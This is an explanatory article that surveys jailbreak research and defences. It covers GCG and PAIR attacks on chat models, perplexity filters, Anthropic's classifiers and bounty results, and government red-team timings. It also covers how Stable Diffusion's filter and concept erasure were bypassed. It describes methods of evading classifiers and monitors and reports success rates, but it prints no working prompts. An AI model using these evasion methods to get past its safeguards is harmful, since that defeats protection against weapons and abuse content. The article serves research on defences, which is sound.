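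Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. As Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times*, the companies could block the particular strings, but Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, said anyone could quickly make as many more as they wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were working on defences, and Google said it would keep improving those built into its chatbot, Bard.

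A filter can look for nonsense instead of particular strings. Two months after the attack appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

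A text's perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, and 5,000 if each probability is 1 in 5,000. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity because each word makes some of the next ones likely.

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in Zou's set, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter. On four of five open models, the filter caught every prompt with a GCG string, and on the fifth it missed 1%. A second version, which checked short stretches of text separately, caught them all. But the first version also flagged an average of 6.3% of harmless prompts, and the second flagged 8.9%. That is too many for a chatbot to reject outright, so they suggest using the filter to choose which prompts get further checks.

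An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the search:

total loss = (1 − α) × loss for the agreeing opening + α × loss for improbable text

A larger α favours more natural text. In these tests, GCG couldn't satisfy both aims well. When its strings almost always passed the first filter, only about 20% passed the second, and the attack worked no better than the plain request. Shorter strings did better, but at most 32% passed the second filter. Jain and colleagues thought this might make text easier to defend than images, unless someone developed a better search.

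Later searches found attack strings that were harder to detect by perplexity. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), perplexity perfectly separated ordinary GCG strings from natural prompts on three models. After the researchers adapted the search to the filter, the new strings had perplexity well below that of natural prompts. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested a different attack on a small sample and found that it raised average perplexity in only 9 of 21 cases. Ordinary texts also varied so much in perplexity that no threshold worked well.

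When Google tested defences for its Gemini models, it found that a perplexity filter was still very effective against unreadable text but did poorly against readable attacks, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The researchers also warn that computer code, web addresses and mathematics can trigger the filter because they are improbable as text.

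### Language models that write jailbreaks

In October 2023, a team at the University of Pennsylvania automated the search for readable prompts by using one language model to attack another. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). The attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a third model judges whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the attacker receives the answer and the verdict, uses them to identify improvements, and writes another prompt. PAIR runs many of these conversations in parallel, with up to 90 prompts per request in the main tests.

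PAIR largely automated the writing of persona prompts. The researchers instructed its attacker model to use role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority. Role-play was the most effective, and produced jailbreaks for 82 of the 88 requests on which PAIR succeeded against Vicuna.

They tested seven models on 100 harmful requests. For comparison, they ran GCG on the two open models and tried ten popular prompts from the Jailbreak Chat website, many of which used the DAN or AIM personas.

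| Target | PAIR success | Average prompts per PAIR success | GCG success | Average success of ten copied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | not tested | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | not tested | 3% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | not tested | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none succeeded | not tested | 0% |
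| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | not tested | 17% |

The last column understates how well copied prompts worked, because it averages ten individual prompts, while PAIR could keep trying until one worked. This can't explain the whole gap on GPT-4, where ten prompts that each work on about 3% of requests can together cover at most about 30%, well short of PAIR's 48%. On GPT-3.5, the ten prompts together might have matched PAIR.

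Chao and colleagues' 2% success rate for GCG on Llama 2 is far below the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for individual strings on the same model. The studies used different requests and judges, and Chao and colleagues do not explain the difference. In a check against human labels, their judge missed 47% of real jailbreaks and mistook 7% of harmless answers for jailbreaks. The misses would lower PAIR's measured success rate, but PAIR can make up to 90 attempts, any of which could be wrongly counted as a jailbreak, so the net effect is unclear.

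PAIR usually found its jailbreaks with the first or second prompt in a conversation, so its success seems to come more from trying many different ideas than from the iterative refinement it is named for. The results also depended on which model wrote the prompts. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker, but on only 69% with GPT-3.5, perhaps because of GPT-3.5's own safety training.

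PAIR's readable prompts were harder to filter than GCG's strings. On Vicuna, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. PAIR's rate fell from 48% to 40% on GPT-4 and more sharply on GPT-3.5, from 51% to 17%. Another defence, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the results. It cut PAIR's success rate to 25% on GPT-4 and 39% on Vicuna. Chao and colleagues developed their prompts without either defence in place, so an attacker who could test against the defences might do better.

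Of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini Pro. The rate for GCG strings was 4% on both, although they did slightly better than PAIR's prompts on GPT-3.5 (57% against 52%).

### The skill, computing power and access each attack needs

Copying a DAN prompt took no technical skill, while using GCG or PAIR required running a program. Chao and colleagues measured the resources these two automated methods used to attack Vicuna.

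| | Copied DAN prompt | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Copying and pasting | Running a search on a model's internals | Running a program that connects language models |
| Computing power | An ordinary device | 1.8 hours on a specialist chip, with 72 GB of memory | 34 seconds on an ordinary processor, with 366 MB of memory and about $0.03 in fees |
| Access | The chatbot | The internals of an open model, then the chatbot | The ability to send prompts to the models and read the answers |

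PAIR needed few prompts on Vicuna partly because that model was weakly guarded. On Llama 2, a successful jailbreak took 56 prompts on average, and PAIR never found one for 96% of requests. GCG's long search is less of a drawback for someone who wants a universal string, because one search can serve many requests. Anyone can then copy the string as easily as a DAN prompt, and a company can block it just as easily once it becomes known. PAIR writes new text for each request, so there is no single prompt to block.

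Automation can also strengthen attacks that no longer work well. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that automated revision improved 44 of 47 published attacks and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%.

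## How long it now takes to break a guarded chat model

Most attacks in 2022 and 2023 had to get past only a chat model's refusal training and sometimes a simple filter. Some companies have since added classifiers, separate models that check the conversation for harmful content. Researchers can test whether this has made jailbreaking harder by measuring how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak. Testing a fixed list of old prompts is less informative, because an attacker whose prompt fails can write another.

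Most of these measurements concern universal jailbreaks, single methods that reliably get past the safeguards for many harmful requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why Anthropic, where most of them worked, focused on these. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need details rather than textbook generalities for many separate steps, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that worked on one question in ten wouldn't help them much.

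### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's system has an input classifier, which checks what the user sends, and an output classifier, which checks the answer. Anthropic trains both using a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a list that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

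The researchers used the constitution to produce training data. They had a language model without refusal training generate requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They then translated and reworded these examples, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate further attacks. Contractors supplied harmless requests so that the classifiers would also learn what to allow. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

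A chatbot shows its answer while it is still writing, so a check on the finished text would come too late. After every token, the output classifier therefore estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. In training, the classifier minimises

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, p_t)

y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y, and the formula sums it over all the tokens. The next-token loss helps the classifier stay good at predicting text, and λ sets the weight of that loss.

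### The prototype and the public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people to attack the system through HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that worked on all ten. An answer counted if an automated grader found that it had at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards.

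Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours over two months trying to break the guarded model, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. Many of the better scores came from exploiting the grader, for instance with very long answers that happened to contain the expected terms. One report seemed to succeed, but the team traced the result to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

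To show how much partial success would help an attacker, the researchers imagine a weapon that takes N steps to make. They assume an attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of the steps, as their most successful participant did. The chance of getting detailed answers for every step is then 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They call the model illustrative because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and someone may complete a step with partial information.

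The prototype was too strict to sell because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then built a version with smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless content, this time aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the new classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They rose more for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers required 23.7% more computing power.

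Automated tests use prompts that somebody has already thought of. In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

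The conditions mostly favoured the attackers. An automated grader told them whether an answer was good enough, which someone trying to make a weapon could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally watch for people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the holes they found. The seven-day limit was a disadvantage, since a real attacker could keep trying for longer.

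Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps in the protection.

### The second generation

Further testing showed that the original output classifier could miss an answer that was harmful only in light of the user's question, because it checked answers without the questions. Anthropic then replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks each part of the answer together with the conversation before it (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

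This cost 50% more to run, so the team next put a small classifier in front to screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself.

In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. It uses the activations, numbers that the chat model has already calculated while writing its answer, and computes

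p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For one open-weight model that the researchers use as an example, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

Paid attackers tried to jailbreak all four designs. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

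| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (original = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

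Attackers reported that the four universal jailbreaks of the original design took an average of 27 hours each to find. The one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours.

The cost clearly fell, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the questions and rewards between tests, and the designs guarded different Claude models. The count of zero for the third design covers only attempts made under the reward scheme. Expert attackers outside the scheme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

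Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. But their own version of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for little of the drop.

### The AI Security Institute's times

Anthropic's figures cover only its own defences, but the UK government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems from many developers since 2023. Its red team, staff who act as attackers, times how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) contains four comparisons of these times. The report does not name the models. The exact times for the second provider come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the red team, Davies (2025).

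| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | more than 7 hours |
| Two providers' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row is the best evidence that jailbreaks have become harder. For the older model, the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the model then complied with 98% of the harmful requests. The newer model required a new and more complex attack, which succeeded on 89% of them. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

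The other rows show the limits of that trend. A company that has spent heavily on guarding against biological weapons may have left other subjects almost as exposed as before, and an attacker can choose a provider that has spent less. The Institute even found that models answered some harmful requests within a protected subject without any jailbreak. Developers of open-weight models also can't patch copies that people have downloaded.

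The safeguards have made attacks harder, and for some models much harder, but the Institute's red team still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

### Investment and general capability

Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand what an attacker was doing and resist on their own. The Institute checked this with data from a public contest in which people attacked AI agents from six providers, comparing the attack success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but a linear fit to GPQA scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097).

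This rules out a strong link in the contest data but doesn't show what made the difference. It also concerns agents and many kinds of request, not the biological questions behind the seven-hour figure. The comparison of two subjects on one model is more informative, because the model was equally capable in both cases, yet jailbreaking it on one subject took 30 times as long as on the other. The AI Security Institute attributes such gaps mainly to the effort companies put into building and testing defences, including monitors trained for a particular subject. It also says that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary users, so effort is probably not the whole explanation.

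A chat model's capability can even help an attacker. If the model understands a language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't, the monitor may miss a harmful exchange in that language. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt warned of such mismatches in *Jailbroken*.

### What an expert hour leaves out

Davies calls the time to break a model "a pretty rough metric". Each figure in the table is a time for one model, not an average over many attempts by different people. The time depends on what the experts already knew, and the ten-minute result was so short because they could use an attack that was already public. The metric also covers only the first person to succeed, and others may then need only minutes to copy the jailbreak.

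The Institute's seven hours can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 3,700, because the first figure is the time one expert took to succeed and the second is the combined effort of 339 people, most of whom failed.

The hours needed to break a model also don't measure how useful its answers are. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, the model's accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore get much less accurate answers. But the Institute found that its own universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It still cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because a novice might be unable to use the information.

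Automation creates a further problem because it replaces expert hours with computing time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Defenders also use automation. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. This figure measures OpenAI's effort, so it can't be used to estimate how long an outsider would need to find one.

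### Results from 2026

The Institute's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is much longer than the ten minutes the Institute had reported for subjects other than biology. The models may not be comparable, but the result suggests that at least one company has extended strong safeguards to cover hacking. The newspaper also reports that the Institute had found major gaps in every leading model it tested.

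In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured effort in dollars instead of hours. They split known jailbreaks into 67 components and combined them automatically. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on each of four models, with requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

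| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the last two costs are statistical lower bounds, because the team found nothing it could use to calculate a price. Grok's price for cyberattacks alone was $24.

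Newer models were not always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects they found about as many or more on Grok 4.5. By contrast, the previous Claude and GPT models had already withstood all the combinations.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, the kind that PAIR introduced and that determined attackers would use. The zeros therefore mean that two companies have blocked a large family of low-effort attacks, but they are weak evidence about attacks that take more effort. Someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the FAR.AI researchers. The article also reports that an alleged jailbreak of Claude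 Fable 5, limited to a narrow range of cyber requests, led the US government to shut down access to the model days after its launch.

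## Stable Diffusion: a published filter and erased concepts

Researchers found ways around an image generator's safeguards before ChatGPT existed. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022, with weights anyone could download and an output filter meant to block explicit pictures. The developers had added the filter only three days earlier, without documenting it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out from the published code how the filter operated, and described it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). Their paper appeared in October 2022, about three months before the earliest known DAN prompt.

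### How the filter judged a picture

The filter acts after the model has finished a picture. OpenAI's CLIP encoder turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers. The filter then calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of 17 stored concept embeddings, which the developers made by running words and short phrases through CLIP's text encoder. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If the picture's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image. The thresholds are this low because CLIP gives even a picture and an accurate caption a fairly low similarity.

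Suppose a picture's embedding has length 10, the stored embedding for "nude" has length 5, and the top line of the cosine formula comes to 9.25. Then

similarity = 9.25 / (10 × 5) = 0.185

The threshold for "nude" is 0.19, so the picture passes this check. If the top line were 10, the similarity would be 0.20 and the filter would black out the picture.

The filter also stores three "special care" embeddings, all of phrases describing children. When a picture comes close to one of these, the filter lowers the other 17 thresholds by 0.01. The threshold for the picture in the example would then be 0.18, and the filter would block it.

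### What it covered and what it missed

The developers had published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. To find the words, Rando and colleagues ran long word lists through the same encoder and looked for matches, as someone might test common passwords against a stolen password file. In about a minute on a rented graphics chip, they recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. All of the concepts concerned nudity or sex.

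The filter therefore had nothing to compare a violent picture with. The researchers generated scenes of killing and gore, including some that showed children, and the filter stopped none of them. It also did not block realistic pictures of public figures in invented situations.

Even nudity passed the filter when it was only part of a detailed scene. An embedding describes the whole picture, so each unrelated object moves the embedding further from the stored concept. About half of the explicit pictures produced from one detailed description passed. Rando and colleagues call this "prompt dilution" and suggest that a filter could divide a picture into parts and check each one.

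The same comparison caused false alarms. The filter blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, though none of them was explicit. It blocked none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the stored concepts.

The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues thought hiding them did more harm than good, because people who built products on Stable Diffusion could not tell that they needed a separate check for violence.

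Users could easily have removed even a more thorough filter, because they could run Stable Diffusion on their own computers. A tutorial from August 2022, the month of the release, advertised in its title a way to remove the filter in five seconds. Some users did not need to remove the filter themselves. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) tested Lexica, a public website that offered Stable Diffusion, and found that it generated pictures the filter would have withheld.

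### Cleaner training data

If users can remove the safeguards around a model, a developer can try to change the model itself. Rando and colleagues expected careful selection of training pictures to prevent more misuse than any output filter. Stable Diffusion's makers had trained the first version on pictures collected from the web, including some that the dataset's creators had marked as inappropriate. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, they removed explicit pictures from the training data and trained again.

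Filtering the training data roughly halved the number of pictures showing nudity. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 the same 4,703 prompts and used an automatic detector to look for exposed body parts. It found 796 such pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Users also complained that the new version drew worse, but training is so expensive that it is hard to establish whether removing pictures from the data was the cause. Schramowski and colleagues point out that the developers had filtered the data for the image generator but not for the text encoder, which had learned from other data.

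### Guiding the model away from a subject

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in November 2022, leaves the weights alone and changes how the model uses them. At each step, Stable Diffusion normally estimates the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once without any text (u) and once with the user's prompt (p). It then exaggerates the difference, so that the picture follows the prompt closely:

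estimate = u + s × (p − u)

where s sets how strongly the prompt counts. Safe Latent Diffusion makes a third estimate, c, using a fixed text that lists unwanted subjects such as violence, nudity and drug use. It then subtracts a safety term:

estimate = u + s × (p − u − γ), where γ = μ × (c − u)

The difference c − u is the direction in which the unwanted subjects would move the picture. The method sets μ to zero wherever the prompt isn't moving the picture in that direction, so that the rest of the picture changes as little as possible.

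To test this, the team built a set of prompts called Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P, which later studies of image safeguards have used heavily. They searched Lexica's collection of real users' prompts with 26 keywords and phrases, took up to 250 results for each, and removed duplicates, which left the 4,703 prompts that Gandikota's team later used. A standard tool for detecting abusive language flagged only 1.5% of them, so a filter that looked for offensive wording would have missed nearly all of them.

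Stable Diffusion 1.4 nevertheless produced an inappropriate picture 39% of the time, according to two automatic classifiers. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced this to 29% at its mildest setting and 9% at its strongest. A simpler technique, the negative prompt, reduced it to 18% by replacing the noise estimate made without text with one for the unwanted subjects. The researchers estimated that the classifiers wrongly flag harmless pictures at a rate of roughly 9%, so many of the pictures still flagged under the strongest setting may have been harmless.

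Safe Latent Diffusion's effect on image quality depends on the measure. Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. The strongest setting raised FID from 14.43 to 18.76. But people comparing pairs of pictures judged the one from Safe Latent Diffusion as good or better 63.6% of the time.

The guidance also corrected some bias from the training data. With neutral prompts about bodies in 50 countries, the original model produced nudity in 35% of pictures on average, and in more than 75% for Japan. A strong guidance setting cut these figures to about 9% and 12%. But someone running the model at home can leave out the guidance's third estimate as easily as the filter.

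### How concept erasure works

Gandikota and colleagues wanted a change that would stay in the weights when people downloaded them. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the thing to remove and no pictures of it. It trains the model to do by itself roughly what Safe Latent Diffusion does from outside:

1. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other.
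2. The copy in training starts a picture of the unwanted concept and stops partway.
3. The frozen copy estimates the noise in this unfinished picture twice, with the concept's name (c) and without any text (u). The difference, c − u, is what the name contributes.
4. The developer calculates a target that points the opposite way: target = u − η × (c − u).
5. The developer adjusts the copy in training so that its estimate, when it receives the name, moves towards the target. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, 1,000 times in these experiments.

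Suppose u is 0.5 and c is 0.8 for a single number in the picture, so the name adds 0.3. With η set to 1, the target is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. After training, the name therefore shifts the picture away from the concept by as much as it used to shift it towards the concept. A larger η makes the shift away larger.

The result also depends on which weights the developer trains. Cross-attention weights bring the words of the prompt into the picture. Training only these mostly affects prompts that contain the concept's name, which suits erasing an artist's style. The model often drew nudity even when the prompt didn't mention it, so for nudity the team trained the other weights.

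On the I2P prompts, ESD cut the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. The retrained version 2.0 produced 417, and retraining it took far more computing. ESD hardly changed image quality on harmless prompts. Raising the erasure strength η from 1 to 10 removed 92% of the nudity instead of 83%, but a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures then fell by 34% instead of 7%.

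Whole categories of object were harder to remove cleanly. The team erased ten, one at a time. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, but its accuracy on the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches remained the most recognisable after erasure, at 54.2%, because the model stopped drawing the crosses but still drew the buildings.

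Other methods use a different target. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that trains the model to treat the unwanted concept as a broader category, so a prompt for a particular character might produce a generic one.

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in their abstract that erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Their experiments did not test this, because the prompts came from people using ordinary Stable Diffusion who were not trying to get around an erased model.

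### Searching for what erasure left behind

Erasure changes what the model does with a name. It can leave the ability to draw the thing intact, in which case some other input may still reach it. Four attacks published between September 2023 and 2024 share one idea, which is to search for an input whose internal representation matches that of the missing concept. In symbols, they look for an input x that does the following:

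minimise distance(R(x), R(concept))

R can be the text embedding or the model's noise estimates. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes the noise-estimate version as a search for a prompt that makes the erased model's estimates match those of the original. The resulting prompt is often as unreadable as the attack strings that GCG produces for chat models.

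#### Prompting4Debugging

In *Prompting4Debugging*, Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) assumed white-box access to the guarded model and also used an unguarded copy of Stable Diffusion. They tested ESD, two strong settings of Safe Latent Diffusion, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 with negative prompts. For each guarded model, they kept only the I2P prompts that had produced nudity on the unguarded model but three safe pictures on the guarded one. They ran two versions of their search and counted a prompt as a failure of the safeguard if any of three new pictures was unsafe.

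| Guarded model | Prompts tested | Random words added | Better of the two searches | Either search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 361 | 14.1% | 50.7% | 66.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 112 | 23.1% | 37.8% | 55.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 204 | 22.9% | 38.7% | 52.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 with negative prompts | 209 | 18.2% | 25.4% | 41.0% |

The column for random words shows that some of the success needs no search, only a changed prompt and three more tries. The search still did better on every model, and by a wide margin on ESD. The safeguards can't be ranked from these rows, because each row uses a different set of prompts. ESD was tested on the most prompts because it had originally stopped the most.

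Safe Latent Diffusion's lower rates are also partly misleading, because its guidance made weaknesses harder to find without removing them. When Chin and colleagues switched the guidance off during one of the searches and back on for the test, the rate for the maximum setting rose from 25.7% to 41.0%.

The clearest evidence that erasure had only hidden a concept comes from French horns. After Gandikota's team erased them, a classifier recognised a horn in 0.4% of the pictures made from prompts that named it. Chin's two searches brought horns back for 72.7% of prompts. Each prompt was allowed up to six pictures, but at 0.4% per picture, six tries would produce a horn only about 2.4% of the time. The two teams used different classifiers, which can hardly explain so large a gap.

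The researchers also took prompts that had worked on all four guarded models and tried them on other image generators. The prompts succeeded 56.1% of the time on SDXL (a later Stable Diffusion model), 30.7% on Midjourney and 8.8% on DALL-E 3, which refused some requests and left the nudity out of most of the pictures it did generate.

#### UnlearnDiffAtk

*To Generate or Not?* (2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, another white-box search, and tested it on ESD and a second erasure method, Forget-Me-Not. In these tests, subtly altered prompts could make the models draw unsafe subjects, artistic styles and objects that their developers had tried to remove. The paper proposed the attack as a standard test for erasure, and later work has used it that way.

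#### Ring-A-Bell

An attacker can sometimes prepare prompts offline, without seeing or querying the guarded model. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs only a text encoder such as CLIP. The method compares the embeddings of paired sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether a scene is violent, and averages the differences to get a direction for that concept. It then searches for a prompt whose embedding lies further in that direction.

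Hsu and colleagues started with 95 I2P prompts for nudity and 250 for violence. The defenses they attacked included ESD, Forget-Me-Not, three settings of Safe Latent Diffusion, negative prompts and Concept Ablation, which erases a concept by steering it toward a broader category. They report that their prompts increased the success rate against most of these defenses by more than 30%. They also got prompts past the safeguards of online services, including Midjourney.

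The black-box method worked even though its search never used the erased models, so it could not have exploited quirks of a particular one. It relied on associations in a text encoder that most of the erasure methods had left unchanged.

#### MMA-Diffusion

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) write in *MMA-Diffusion* that Ring-A-Bell brings back a subject but gives little control over the scene. Their attack starts from a description of a particular forbidden picture and uses white-box access to Stable Diffusion 1.5 to search for a different prompt that has nearly the same text embedding but contains no words from a list of sensitive terms. They then used the resulting prompts to attack other models.

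| Target | Access | At least one of four pictures unsafe | Single picture unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | White-box | 83.4% | 67.5% |
| SDXL | Black-box | 73.7% | 44.8% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | Black-box | 76.7% | 53.4% |

These figures average the verdicts of three automatic detectors. If every picture from SDXL had an independent 44.8% chance of being unsafe, at least one of four tries would succeed about 91% of the time. The measured rate was 73.7%, which shows that some prompts work repeatedly and others hardly ever.

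Only the last row concerns a safeguard inside the generator. When the same guarded model made four pictures from a hand-written sexual prompt in I2P, at least one was unsafe 33.4% of the time. The other two rows mainly show that a list of forbidden words is a poor prompt filter. Yang and colleagues also report success rates of 83.3% on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai, another online service, with ten queries allowed. Six people judged the pictures.

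A second part of the attack targets Stable Diffusion's original output filter when a user uploads a picture for the model to edit. The program changes the uploaded pixels slightly so that the model's output is less similar to the stored concepts that trigger the filter. Calculating these changes requires the filter's embeddings, which the developers had published.

### Training against the attacks

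Developers can include such attacks in the erasure process. In adversarial training, a program searches for an input that brings the concept back, and the developer trains the model to respond to that input as if the concept were absent. The program then searches again on the changed model. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes two such methods, AdvUnlearn and Receler, both based on ESD. Each also penalizes changes to what the model draws for a list of concepts to keep. AdvUnlearn resisted attacks best when its developers changed the text encoder instead of the network that estimates noise, which fits Ring-A-Bell's success in exploiting an unchanged encoder.

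*M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that adversarial training makes text attacks less effective. But someone with the model's weights can also use other inputs. The benchmark tested embeddings learned directly from example pictures, which need not correspond to any words, and "inverted latents", starting points calculated by running the drawing process backwards from a real picture. An erased aeroplane reappeared with both methods, though not with simple text prompts.

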